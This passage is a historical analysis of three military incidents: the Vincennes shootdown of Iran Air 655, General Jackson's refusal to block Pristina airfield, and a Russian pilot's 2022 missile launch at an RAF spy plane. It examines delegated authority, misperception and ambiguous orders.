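Iran and Iraq were at war, and since 1984 both had been attacking merchant ships in the Gulf. In 1987 the United States began escorting Kuwaiti tankers that it had put under the American flag. That May an Iraqi aircraft attacked the American frigate Stark by mistake, killing 37 sailors.

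Washington then revised the rules of engagement, moving towards the "always" side of the always/never dilemma. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained in his review of Fogarty's report that commanders did "not have to be shot at before responding" and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their units. The naval command in the Gulf put it more bluntly in an order: "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Captains still had to identify an aircraft positively before firing, unless it committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent, which the captain on the spot judged.

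Two other instructions made it harder to recognise an innocent aircraft. Ships had to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". They also had to treat a suicide attack as the most serious threat and expect the attacking craft to behave normally until the last moment, so a captain who took this literally could hardly count normal behaviour as a sign of innocence.

In April 1988 American and Iranian forces fought in the Gulf, and Iranian fighters took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used. In late June Iran moved F-14 fighters there, and American intelligence warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times, including 125 challenges to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Yet the Omani control centre for the area handled at least 1,775 commercial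 flights in one week that July.

### The fight with the gunboats

Early on 3 July the frigate Elmer Montgomery reported that armed boats of Iran's Revolutionary Guards were questioning merchant ships near the Strait of Hormuz. The Vincennes went north to investigate and sent its helicopter ahead. At about 9.15 a.m. the helicopter's crew reported that one group of boats had fired at them. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, the most detailed criticism of Rogers and of the inquiry, the pilot later admitted under oath that he had flown within two or three miles of the boats, although his instructions were to stay at least four miles away.

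Rogers took the Montgomery under his command and steamed towards the boats at high speed. At 9.39 he asked for permission to fire. The headquarters of Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force from Bahrain, asked him to verify that the boats were not leaving. Rogers replied that they were closing on his ships. He received permission at 9.41 and opened fire at 9.43.

Crowe told Congress in 1992 that the boats had turned towards the Vincennes at 9.42. If Crowe remembered the data correctly, Rogers's report was not yet true when he used it to get permission to fire. A navy film crew on the bridge had also recorded an Iranian crew relaxing on deck as the cruiser passed. However, Fogarty's witnesses described two groups of boats closing to about four miles before Rogers asked to fire. Less could not check Rogers's report because his data link was not working, so he depended on Rogers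 for the facts, much as Washington had depended on MacArthur.

The Vincennes had meanwhile entered Iranian territorial waters. The rules allowed a ship to pursue an attacker there only while the attacker remained an imminent threat. Fogarty concluded that Rogers had applied the rules correctly. The U.S. Naval Institute article objects that the boats were at least seven miles away when the chase began and seem to have been heading home. This objection is fairly persuasive, particularly because the boats had much lighter guns. The public version of Fogarty's report did not mention that the ship had entered Iranian waters.

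Some officers nearby already thought Rogers too aggressive. Commander David Carlson of the frigate Sides wrote in 1989 that people had nicknamed the Vincennes "Robo Cruiser", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*. On 2 June Rogers had ordered the Sides to take up position behind an Iranian frigate that was lawfully searching a merchant ship. Carlson's predecessor, Captain Robert Hattan, protested that this would inflame the situation, and headquarters told the Vincennes to back off. Carlson was not a neutral witness by the time he told this story, but Hattan confirmed it.

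The chase brought the cruiser close to Bandar Abbas and under a civilian air route in the middle of a gunfight. Any aircraft that took off from the airfield would now look like part of the battle.

### Seven minutes

Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off at 9.47, twenty-seven minutes late. The Vincennes detected it almost immediately, 47 nautical miles away. The ship's Aegis combat system linked a powerful radar to computers and missiles and could follow many aircraft at once, but it could not identify their type. An officer who knew the system told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that it was "all automatic with one exception", identification.

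The crew labelled the aircraft "unknown assumed enemy", as their orders required. A sailor checked the airline timetable but overlooked the flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes the mistake to the dark control room, a change of time zone and the flight's late departure.

At about 9.50 the identification supervisor announced that the aircraft was an F-14. He had seen a reply from a transponder, a device that answers a radar signal with a code. The reply was in Mode II, which military aircraft use, and its code matched one that Iranian F-14s had been using. In the same minute one of the cruiser's two main guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other gun, and the turn threw books and loose equipment around the control room.

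A minute later the Vincennes told Less's headquarters that it would shoot at the F-14 at 20 miles unless the plane turned away. Headquarters agreed, but told Rogers to warn the aircraft first. One officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

Rogers held his fire at 20 miles because his ship had detected no radar signals from the supposed fighter. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped track aircraft, began to report that it was descending. Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig, Rogers's main adviser on air defence, passed this on. At 9:54:05 Rogers turned the firing key. Two missiles hit the airliner 38 seconds later, eight miles from the ship. The airliner was at 13,500 feet, still climbing, and inside its assigned air corridor.

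### Evidence that could not clear an airliner

Rogers had a long list of reasons to think the aircraft hostile, but most of them were weak. An observation is evidence of an attack only if an attacker is more likely than an airliner to produce it. In Bayes's rule, the odds that the aircraft is an attacker, after an observation, equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio:

P(observation, if attacker) / P(observation, if airliner)

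If the ratio is close to one, the observation should hardly change anyone's mind, however alarming it feels.

The airliner did not answer the radio warnings. The command had itself warned arriving ships in a briefing that neither Iranian military aircraft nor airliners would answer on the military distress frequency. The Vincennes also sent warnings on the civilian distress frequency, but the pilot was climbing out of Bandar Abbas, busy talking to air traffic control, and probably was not listening. If he was, he may not have known that the warnings were for him. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, the navy later acknowledged to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, that only one warning was unmistakable. The Sides sent it 40 seconds before the launch.

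American ships also pointed their missile-guidance radar at Iranian aircraft as a warning. Carlson recalled that military pilots turned back when this happened. Airliners normally carry no equipment that detects such a radar, so an aircraft that kept coming was, if anything, behaving more like an airliner. The aircraft was inside its 20-mile-wide corridor, but Rogers thought it suspicious that it was three or four miles from the centre.

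The reported Mode II reply and descent were much stronger evidence, because Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II and airliners do not normally dive minutes after take-off. Both reports were false, but if they had been true, Rogers would have had good reason to fire.

Rogers's superiors disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crowe thought it unlikely that the report of a descent was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and had ordered the inquiry, thought the last report "may have been pivotal". Crist is probably right, since Rogers had let the aircraft pass his own 20-mile limit and fired only after hearing that it was diving.

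If Crowe was right that the false report of a descent made no difference, the rules of engagement were more at fault, because a captain with an accurate report of the altitude might have shot down the same airliner. Fogarty nevertheless recommended no change to the rules. Crist ordered a correction to the instruction to label everything from Iran an assumed enemy.

### The machine, its displays and the crew

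Aegis tracked the airliner accurately. It recorded a steady climb, a speed of about 380 knots near the end of the flight, and a single transponder code in the mode that civilian aircraft use. Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied only on the system's data, he might not have fired.

But the displays made the altitude easy to miss. Rogers and his senior officers watched large screens that showed each aircraft's position, course and speed but could not show its altitude as it changed. To find the altitude, an operator had to select the aircraft and pick the number out of a list on a small panel on his console. He could tell whether the aircraft was climbing only by comparing that number with an earlier one he remembered. After visiting a mock-up of the control room, Crowe recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

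The transponder equipment was even more misleading. When the identification supervisor selected the airliner, his receiver began picking up replies from that distance. It did not follow the aircraft automatically, and he did not adjust it for almost 90 seconds. By then the airliner had moved on, but the receiver was still picking up signals from the area around Bandar Abbas. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the Mode II reply. On his display, the reply would have appeared to come from the airliner.

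The track numbers that ships give to aircraft may also have caused confusion. The Vincennes first called the airliner 4474, then adopted the number 4131 from the Sides. A British warship soon used 4474 for an American aircraft about 110 miles away, and one operator on the Vincennes called up that number for five seconds. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the "F-14" at 445 knots, well above the airliner's speed. Fogarty ruled out two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but someone may have looked up the old number and read the wrong aircraft's data. Rogers later claimed that the reappearance of 4474 contributed to his decision. The U.S. Naval Institute article points out that this can't explain his first decision to shoot, because he made it before the number reappeared.

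None of this fully accounts for the reports of a descent, because the petty officer who made them had a panel in front of him that showed the airliner climbing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect a particular event unconsciously distort what they see to fit it. Once the petty officer believed an F-14 was attacking, he may have misread the climb as a dive. He also thought the officer coordinating the ship's anti-aircraft weapons was weak, so he took the lead and ended up shouting his reports.

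Fogarty's simpler explanation is that the petty officer may have confused altitude with range. This fits one detail of the petty officer's testimony fairly well. He remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was ten miles away, but the tapes show it at almost 13,000 feet at that distance.

The tapes also show the crew coping badly with stress. The weapons coordinator repeatedly pressed the button to engage while the system was prompting him to select a weapon, and another man pressed a single button more than twenty times without effect. Lustig could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but did not. He said of the men reporting to him that he "had no reason to doubt them".

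In *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes* (1990), the political scientist Gene Rochlin argues that stress explains too little. He says the inquiry asked whether the captain had acted reasonably on the information he was given, when it should have asked how that information became so wrong. This criticism is fair, because warships exist to fight, and a control room that works only when everyone is calm is badly designed or badly run.

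Rochlin is less convincing when he contrasts the Vincennes with the Sides, a simpler ship 18 miles away that he says correctly identified the airliner. Carlson thought the aircraft was an F-14, though he judged it harmless because it was climbing, slow and giving off no radar signals, and because no F-14 had ever attacked a ship. Some of his men had recognised the transponder code as that of a commercial flight, but he did not learn this in time. He was also under less pressure, since he was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading for his ship. He was astonished to hear that Rogers meant to shoot, but supposed that the Vincennes "must know something I don't know". He later regretted not pressing for another check of the code.

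Letting the machine decide might not have saved the airliner. It would not have made the crew's mistake of thinking the aircraft was diving. But if programmed with the same instructions, it would also have started by classifying an aircraft from Iran as an enemy, and it might have treated silence as hostile. Machines can misidentify aircraft too, as Patriot missile systems did before American crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

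### Why nobody had to disobey

This was misperception under delegated authority, the same mistake the imaginary French captain made when he fired on refugees at dusk. There may have been breaches earlier in the morning, when the helicopter flew too close to the boats and the cruiser entered Iranian waters. But the rules allowed Rogers to fire at an aircraft he honestly believed was attacking. He consulted his superiors, but this helped very little because Less's staff had no independent information and approved shooting at the F-14 that the Vincennes had described.

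Crowe wrote that Rogers "did what his nation expected of him". Rogers had followed his instructions, but the government had sent the navy to protect shipping and did not want to kill Iranian civilians or give Iran a new grievance. By Horowitz and colleagues' definition, the shot was accidental escalation, caused by human error. Yet the government had made such an error more likely, because after the attack on the Stark it wanted captains to run less risk of waiting too long to fire. This put passing aircraft at greater risk of being fired on by mistake.

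### Regret, compensation and medals

American officials first gave the public the crew's mistaken version. Crowe said that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal corridor. Fogarty's findings contradicted all three claims, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported. On 14 July Vice President George Bush told the United Nations that the Vincennes had acted in self-defence after Iranian boats attacked it.

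Iran accused the United States of shooting down the airliner deliberately, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The accusation was useful to Iran but not absurd, because one of the most advanced warships in the world had destroyed a scheduled flight on its usual route, and the first American explanation was wrong. Like Kennedy's advisers after the U-2 was lost over Cuba, Iran's leaders attributed the shot to the government whose forces had fired it. Fogarty rejected the charge in his report, which appeared in August, when Iran and Iraq were about to begin a ceasefire.

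President Ronald Reagan sent Iran a note of deep regret. The encyclopedia article *Iran Air Flight 655* says the note was not a formal apology, although the Los Angeles Times reported in August that the United States had apologised. Reagan also offered payments to the victims' families. A US government legal opinion, *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements With Foreign Countries*, describes the payments as *ex gratia*, meaning that the payer does not accept a legal duty to pay.

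Iran complained to the ICAO, was dissatisfied with the response, and sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two governments began negotiating in 1994 (Wolters Kluwer, *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal*) and settled in February 1996. The United States agreed to pay $131.8 million, of which $61.8 million was for the airliner case (Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, 1996) and the rest was for other disputes.

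The navy punished nobody. Fogarty found no negligence or culpable conduct by anyone involved. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Crew Gets Upbeat Welcome Home*, Lustig faced a letter of censure for failing to check the reports he passed to Rogers, but Crowe and the secretary of defense, Frank Carlucci, overruled it. Rogers kept his command, and he and several of his officers later received medals. He retired in 1991 and a year later still said, "At no time were we in Iranian territorial waters," despite the navigation data.

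## Kosovo, 1999: a general who refused an order to confront Russian troops

In the Gulf, Captain Rogers proposed a shot and his superiors approved it. In Kosovo, eleven years later, the pressure to act came from a superior. General Wesley Clark, the American commander of NATO's forces, wanted to block a runway to stop Russia from flying in more troops. Lieutenant General Sir Mike Jackson, the British officer who would have had to do it, refused, telling Clark, "I'm not going to start the Third World War for you."

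NATO had bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop Serbian forces from driving ethnic Albanians out of Kosovo, a Serbian province. Russia opposed the bombing but helped persuade the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milosevic, to give in. Under the agreement that followed, Jackson was to lead an international force called KFOR into Kosovo on 12 June 1999 as Serbian troops withdrew. Russia wanted a sector of its own, but NATO feared that this would split Kosovo into a Serb north and an Albanian south.

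### The column from Bosnia

Clark told PBS that Russian peacekeepers serving in Bosnia crossed the river into Yugoslavia at 8.50 a.m. on Friday 11 June. There were between 200 and 250 of them in about 30 armoured vehicles, on which they had hastily painted "KFOR", although KFOR had no Russian contingent. Jackson learned of the column from CNN at about 10.35, according to *Pristina* (Gareth, 2026), a narrative that quotes his memoir at length.

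The American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, was passing through Skopje, in Macedonia, where Jackson had his headquarters. Jackson and his immediate superior, Admiral James Ellis of the US Navy, met her at the airport. She telephoned the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, who denied that anything unusual was happening. Clark remembered Ivanov telling Washington that it was a mistake and that the troops were not going to Kosovo. The same day, President Boris Yeltsin promised President Bill Clinton that the troops would withdraw. That night the Russian troops drove through cheering Serb crowds in Pristina, the capital of Kosovo, and took the airfield hours before NATO arrived.

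It is still unclear who ordered the move. Gareth says it was General Leonid Ivashov, acting with a group of officials that included Ivanov and Vladimir Putin, then head of the security service. If so, Ivanov was lying to Albright. But Bisenic points out in *FEUILLETON 25 years of NATO bombing of Serbia (41)* that Ivashov ran the defence ministry's department of international military cooperation, whose head would normally arrange the minister's trips abroad. Bisenic also infers from Ivashov's words that the General Staff either did not know about the operation or opposed it.

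That can't be true of the whole General Staff, because in early May the head of its main operations directorate, Colonel General Yuri Baluyevsky, had ordered the airborne forces to prepare secretly for a possible deployment to Kosovo. But a staff that prepares an operation doesn't necessarily launch it, as the Japanese General Staff found in 1931.

Yeltsin's part is even harder to establish. The journalist Robert Fox (1999), in *Gen. Strangelove and the Wimps*, thought the orders might have come from officers who resented Russia's exclusion from the peacekeeping arrangements. Engelsberg Ideas' *What Putin learnt from NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo*, by a reporter who watched the column arrive, says the Kremlin ordered the move. Periskopi's *NATO clash Russia for Pristina Airport* cites a Washington Post report, based on intelligence sources, that officials in Moscow, including Yeltsin,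 strongly agreed that Russian troops should have a role in Kosovo. But Yeltsin could have wanted that without approving a dash for the airfield.

Yeltsin may have been lying when he made his promise to Clinton, or he may not have known what his troops were doing. He was ill, and he rambled so badly during the call that he suggested the two presidents meet alone on a submarine.

In Periskopi's *Clark* (2021), Clark says Putin is believed to have prepared the operation and kept quiet about it because it failed. The evidence for this seems thin, and by 2021 Putin was an obvious person to suspect.

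At about 5 a.m. on 12 June, the Russian military attaché in Macedonia brought Jackson a letter saying that the troops held the airfield and intended to stay. By then at least some of the Russian government supported the column, whoever had sent it. Ivanov had already called the move a mistake, so Moscow could have withdrawn the men without much embarrassment, but it chose to use their hold on the airfield to bargain.

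### The order to get there first

When Clark heard about the column on Friday, he called Javier Solana, NATO's secretary general. Solana said Clark must reach the airfield first and had the authority, as supreme commander, to order it. Clark told Jackson to prepare to land four companies of airborne troops there by helicopter.

Jackson had several reasons to dislike the plan. The Serbs had agreed to let KFOR in on Saturday, and they refused his request to come early. Jackson believed their army had survived the bombing almost intact. The road from Macedonia ran through a narrow gorge, where the Serbs had prepared the bridges and tunnels for demolition. He later wrote that a single "bolshy Serb engineer" could have cut the road and left the paratroopers on their own for days or weeks.

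He lost support during the afternoon. The French government withdrew its paratroopers. The Americans offered six attack helicopters but no ground troops, and Jackson's staff, including its American members, concluded that the US government wanted the operation but did not want to risk American lives on it. Jackson took off his rank badge, threw it on the table and decided to resign if Clark insisted. He wrote that this was "an order I felt I could not, in principle, accept".

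He did not have to resign. Clark began their conference call by announcing Yeltsin's promise and said they would wait to see whether he kept it. According to Clark, Washington had decided not to contest the Russian move.

Early press reports confused this episode with a later one. Finn (1999), in *General Jackson 'refused orders'*, connects the remark about a third world war with the airborne assault, and The Irish Times' *'Clash of the generals' hints at US, British tensions* repeats a Newsweek story that Jackson "blankly refused" to carry it out. By his own account, Jackson objected to the assault on Friday but never had to refuse it. WSWS (1999), citing the Sunday Times, dates the remark to a meeting on 24 June. Clark dates the confrontation to Sunday 13 June, as does Jackson in his memoir.

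### Sunday morning in Skopje

With the Russians on the airfield, Clark worried that more would arrive by air. Russia had put several battalions of paratroopers on standby, and Clark wanted helicopters to land on the runway so that transport planes could not. According to the Newsweek story, Ellis declined to send the helicopters, saying Jackson would not support it. On Sunday Clark went to Skopje and gave Jackson the order in person.

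In PBS's *Retired General Wesley Clark's "Waging Modern War"*, Clark describes Jackson as "extremely agitated and emotional". Jackson's side argued that the Russians on the airfield were isolated, that Moscow could not reinforce them by air, and that it made little sense to antagonise a country whose help had just secured the peace. Clark suggested calling Jackson's British superior, General Sir Charles Guthrie, the chief of the defence staff. Guthrie spoke to Jackson, then told Clark that he and General Hugh Shelton, chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, both agreed with Jackson.

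This surprised Clark, who says Washington had suggested blocking the runway. He woke Shelton at about 3 a.m. Washington time. Shelton said he and Guthrie had agreed they did not want a confrontation, but added, "I do support you." Clark replied that in that case Shelton had a policy problem.

Jackson then suggested using British tanks and armoured cars instead of helicopters, and Clark agreed. Jackson expected the British government to veto this, and it did. The government allowed its troops to isolate the airfield but not to block the runway.

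Accounts conflict on Shelton's position. Fox says that Shelton backed Jackson, and the New York Review of Books, reviewing Clark's memoir in 2001, says that he countermanded Clark's proposal. But in September 1999 Shelton told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he found Jackson's actions "troubling". He may have said so at the hearing on his reappointment, which a Senate Armed Services Committee (1999) notice schedules for 9 September. If he did, he had a reason to agree with the committee's chairman, John Warner, who complained of "second-guessing at every level of command". Shelton's telephone remarks in June are probably a better guide. He wanted to support his commander and to avoid a confrontation, and he does not seem to have decided what to do if he could not do both.

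### Two chains of command

Jackson could appeal to London because he belonged to two chains of command. In NATO's chain he reported to Ellis, as a British minister confirmed in Hansard (1999). Ellis reported to Clark, who often skipped Ellis and called Jackson directly. In the British chain Jackson answered to Guthrie and the government.

Clark also had two jobs. As NATO's supreme commander, he answered to the North Atlantic Council, where the member governments decide together. As commander of American forces in Europe, he answered to the secretary of defense, William Cohen, and the president.

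NATO governments keep full command of the troops they lend to the alliance. Fox explains that a NATO commander like Jackson has "operational control", which lets him give orders to other countries' troops for a mission their governments have endorsed, but not for a different one. A country's government or the commander of its contingent can refuse a NATO order that falls outside the agreed mission or harms the country's interests. Officers call this playing a "red card". The agreed mission was to enter Kosovo with Serbian consent and keep the peace. Confronting Russian soldiers was arguably a different mission, so Jackson had good grounds for consulting his government.

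Auerswald and colleagues use the Kosovo war to study officers who serve two principals. They expect such an officer to follow the principal that has more control over his career and monitors him more closely. They also expect him to follow a single government over a committee, because a committee is more likely to send late or confusing instructions. They had Clark in mind, but the argument about careers and committees fits Jackson well. His career depended on London, and Guthrie could give him a clear answer in one telephone call, whereas the Council needed a position that nineteen governments could accept.

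They also warn that an agent may play one principal off against the other. Jackson came close to this when he proposed the tanks to Clark, expecting London to stop the plan. Clark had used his own position in a similar way in Bosnia. When the Pentagon thought him too aggressive, he reportedly told his officers to push further but not to write the strategy down, because it would be "dead" once it circulated.

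Clark attributed the outcome mainly to who had supplied the troops. The British provided the commander and most of the soldiers, and their sector included the airfield. The United States had avoided taking the lead on the ground, so another country "actually set the policies".

Calling Jackson disobedient is therefore a little misleading. He refused an order from his NATO superior, but his own government agreed with him almost at once. If he had obeyed, British troops would have done something that their government refused to allow once it was asked. Clark was not a rogue commander either, because he had reason to think that Washington wanted the runway blocked. The two governments' policies differed, and Washington's was unfinished, but the generals discovered this only when one of them had to act.

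### How dangerous was the runway?

Clark later told Radio Free Europe, as Periskopi reports, that Jackson's remark was "hyperbolic" and had "no basis in reality". He sympathised with Jackson, who he said was exhausted and emotional after negotiating the agreement with the Serbs and moving his troops into Kosovo. According to Elkins in *When thieves fall out*, Clark replied during their argument that blocking the runway would avoid a crisis. His reasoning was sensible, because parked vehicles do not attack anyone and it is easier to turn back a transport plane than to remove a thousand paratroopers who have landed.

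The refusal also hurt NATO. Russia was still demanding its own sector and had less reason to give way if it thought NATO's commander could not get his orders carried out. According to WSWS, Clark complained to Jackson later that month that Jackson was not following orders and had gone through political channels.

Clark was surely right that a world war was very unlikely. NATO had far more troops nearby, and neither Washington nor Moscow wanted to fight over an airfield. But Jackson also had to worry about a smaller clash, which could have killed soldiers on both sides and lost NATO the Russian cooperation it still needed. Adrian Freer, who commanded British paratroopers at the airfield, told Prishtina Insight that the situation was "extremely tense".

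Captain James Blunt, who led the British reconnaissance troops and later became a pop singer, gives a more alarming account. In a BBC interview reported in *UK Captain Confirms Details*, he says he was directly ordered to overpower about 200 Russians. Gareth adds that Blunt and his fellow officers twice asked for the order to be repeated and agreed to risk a court martial rather than attack, until Jackson came on the radio and told them to ignore Clark. Blunt may well have received an order that sounded like this, but it is less certain that it came from Clark. A supreme commander would not normally speak to a captain over a vehicle's radio, and Clark's own accounts describe blocking a runway, not attacking the Russians. An instruction to secure the airfield could easily have become harsher as it passed down the chain of command.

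The value of blocking the runway depended on whether Russian planes could reach it. On Friday a Russian news agency had reported six transports in the air with a thousand soldiers, but NATO intelligence found no sign of them. The United States asked neighbouring countries to close their airspace, and Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria refused to let the Russians through. With the route closed, blocking the runway would have achieved very little, so Jackson's decision looks right. Clark's case would have been much stronger if one of the three countries had let the planes through.

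Without reinforcements, the Russians at the airfield were in a weak position, and British troops surrounded them. On Saturday evening Jackson had gone to meet their commander, General Viktor Zavarzin, and shared a flask of whisky with him while they sheltered from the rain. In the negotiations that followed, Russia gave up its demand for a sector, and its troops served alongside NATO's in several parts of Kosovo. By October about 3,600 of KFOR's nearly 43,000 soldiers were Russian, according to the *Combined Prepared Statement* that Clark, Ellis and Short (1999) submitted to the Senate. They told the senators that the alliance had "worked" and did not mention the quarrel.

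### Refusal as a brake

The freedom that let Ishiwara start a war in Manchuria and Grechko shoot down a U-2 also let Jackson hold back. Arkhipov probably helped restrain the captain of B-59 in much the same way, but Jackson's circumstances were far better. Nobody was shooting at him, he had time to argue, and he could telephone a superior who could overrule the order. An officer alone with a doubtful order must either obey or risk his career on his own judgment. Jackson had been ready to take that risk on Friday, but on Sunday the red card gave him a legitimate way to refuse.

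The same right can also stop orders that should be carried out. Fox reports that NATO entered Kosovo 24 hours late because several contingents, particularly the American one, were not ready, and that this delay let the Russians reach the airfield first. Once KFOR was in Kosovo, governments kept using red cards freely, the Americans most of all. In Feaver's terms, the system leans towards "never". This was useful on 13 June, but it would have been a serious weakness if the Russians or the Serbs had attacked.

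Clark lost his post early, after months of disputes with the Pentagon over how to fight the war. In late July, Shelton called him at a dinner in Lithuania to say that Cohen was replacing him. Jackson later became head of the British Army.

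## The Black Sea, 2022: a pilot who fired on an ambiguous order

On 29 September 2022 a Russian fighter pilot over the Black Sea tried to shoot down a British aircraft with a crew of up to 30, apparently because he misunderstood a few words from a controller on the ground. Unlike General Jackson in Kosovo, who understood his order and argued with it, the pilot seems not to have asked anyone what his order meant. He released two missiles, and both failed. The British and Russian governments then publicly attributed the incident to a technical malfunction.

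### Ninety minutes off Crimea

The British aircraft was an RC-135W Rivet Joint, which the Royal Air Force (RAF) uses to intercept radio and radar signals. From over the Black Sea, it can pick up signals from deep inside Russia and Ukraine (The Aviationist, 2026). Russia had invaded Ukraine that February, and Britain was arming Ukraine but not fighting in the war. The Rivet Joint was unarmed, and Britain had announced its route in advance.

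Two armed Su-27 fighters shadowed the Rivet Joint in international airspace off Russian-occupied Crimea for about 90 minutes, which was not unusual. A BBC investigation a year later, republished as RNZ's *Russian pilot fired at British spy plane, incident covered up as 'malfunction'* (2023), describes what happened next. A Russian ground controller told the pilots something to the effect of "you have the target". One pilot took this as permission and launched a missile, which failed to lock on to the Rivet Joint and missed. The other pilot, who did not think they had permission, swore at him and asked, in effect, what he thought he was doing. The first pilot still released a second missile, which fell from the wing. The Rivet Joint completed its patrol and flew home.

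Its equipment had picked up the Russians' conversation, so the crew may have listened to two pilots arguing about whether to kill them.

### What "you have the target" can mean

A controller might say "you have the target" to check that a pilot's radar has found the right aircraft. He might also mean that this pilot, and not his wingman, is now responsible for following it, or that the pilot should destroy it. The word "target" is also ambiguous, because radar operators use it for anything they are tracking, while a pilot carrying missiles may hear it as something to shoot at.

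Nobody has published the Russian words, and the BBC's source gave only their gist in English. The original may have been just as vague, which would put most of the blame on the controller, or it may have been a standard phrase that the pilot misunderstood, which would put most of the blame on him.

The second pilot's reaction is the best evidence that the order really was ambiguous. If he heard the same message, two pilots on the same mission understood it in opposite ways, much as two sensible captains in 1914 might have disagreed about what counted as a "full-scale attack".

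Still, the ambiguous phrase is not enough to explain the shot. Rivet Joints had patrolled the Black Sea since 2019, and shooting one down could have started a war with NATO. An order to attack was therefore very unlikely before the controller spoke, and a phrase that also fits routine tracking should hardly have made it more likely. The same reasoning applied to the evidence aboard the Vincennes. The pilot may have thought an attack order more plausible, since Ukraine relied on Western intelligence and he may have regarded the aircraft as part of the enemy's war effort. He may also have wanted to fire and heard what he hoped to hear, which would be closer to stretching his guidance than to misunderstanding it.

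TWZ's *Russian Su-27’s Missile Missed RC-135 Spy Plane After Deliberate Launch*, an analysis of the BBC report, lists other safeguards that should have prevented the launch. Pilots would normally have to identify an aircraft by sight before firing, but the Su-27s were too far away for that. The pilot should also have confirmed the order with the ground station. Fighters typically have two arming switches as well as a trigger, but these only prevent accidental launches, not deliberate ones.

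### Code words and read-back

Air forces try to remove this kind of ambiguity by giving certain words a single fixed meaning. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025) lists those used by the American armed forces. In air combat, BOGEY means a radar contact whose identity is unknown. BANDIT means an aircraft positively identified as an enemy, but the term "does not imply direction or authority to engage". An American controller can therefore tell a pilot that he is facing an enemy aircraft without seeming to order an attack. ALSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air Control Communication* (2021) also has separate sections for TARGETED, DECLARE, HOSTILE and SHOOT calls.

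Code words prevent confusion only among people who have learned the same list. On the American list, ATTACK is an announcement that an aircraft is committed to striking a ground target, but anyone who did not know this would probably take it for an order. The manual also marks ATTACK as a word whose meaning differs from NATO's, so even close allies can misunderstand each other. Greg Bagwell, a retired RAF air marshal, suggested to TWZ that the Russian pilot might have misheard a word of this kind and decided that he was cleared to fire.

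Read-back is a second safeguard. The person who receives an order repeats it, and the sender confirms or corrects it. This works well when a word is lost in static, but it is less reliable when both people hear the same words and understand them differently. If the pilot had replied "I have the target", the controller would have understood the phrase as he had meant it and confirmed it. To expose the mistake, the pilot would have had to say what he was about to do, such as "firing at the target". Read-back therefore works best with code words that have only one meaning.

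Bagwell also found it strange that the pilot did not check with his wingman, if only to avoid both of them shooting at the same aircraft. That would have taken a few seconds, and the wingman would evidently have objected. Extra checks favour the "never" side of the always/never dilemma, and they can be fatal if a missile is on its way. Here the delay would not have endangered the Russians, since the Rivet Joint could not shoot back.

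### Malfunction, miss or near shoot-down

The British defence secretary, Ben Wallace, told Parliament about the encounter on 20 October, three weeks after it happened. Hansard's *Ukraine Update* (2022) records his statement. Wallace had suspended the patrols and written to the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu. The Russian ministry replied on 10 October that its investigation had found a technical malfunction of the Su-27, and acknowledged that the incident had taken place in international airspace. Wallace said that the fighter had "released a missile in the vicinity" of the Rivet Joint, that this was not a deliberate escalation, and that "our analysis concurs that it was due to a malfunction". The opposition spokesman accepted this explanation.

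Wallace may have known more than he said. Minutes later he cited the same incident as evidence that Russian forces were "not beyond making the wrong calculation or deciding that the rules do not apply", which does not fit a technical fault well. He also said that he briefed party leaders privately on the most sensitive matters. Five days later, in Hansard's *Ministerial Corrections* (2022), he corrected only his description of the aircraft as "civilian".

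The malfunction story came into doubt in April 2023, after an American airman, Jack Teixeira, put classified documents online. One described the encounter as a "near-shoot down of UK RJ", meaning the Rivet Joint, according to The Aviationist's *Pentagon Leaks* (2023), which draws on the Washington Post. Two unnamed US defence officials told the New York Times, whose report the Deccan Herald carried, that the pilot had locked on to the aircraft and fired because he misinterpreted a radar operator on the ground. A British official responded that a "significant proportion" of the reports was "untrue, manipulated or both", but did not specify which parts.

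When the BBC published its fuller account that September, the Ministry of Defence neither confirmed nor denied it. A spokesman pointed out that Wallace had informed the Commons within three weeks and said the ministry had always intended to "avoid unnecessary escalation", according to Forces News' *Russian pilot 'believed he had permission to shoot down RAF spy plane'*.

Both governments have therefore acknowledged a missile release in international airspace, but the controller's words, the pilot's belief and the argument between the pilots come only from anonymous sources, three for the BBC and two for the New York Times. These sources are probably not independent, because their accounts all seem to go back to the same intercepted conversation, and some of them could be the same people.

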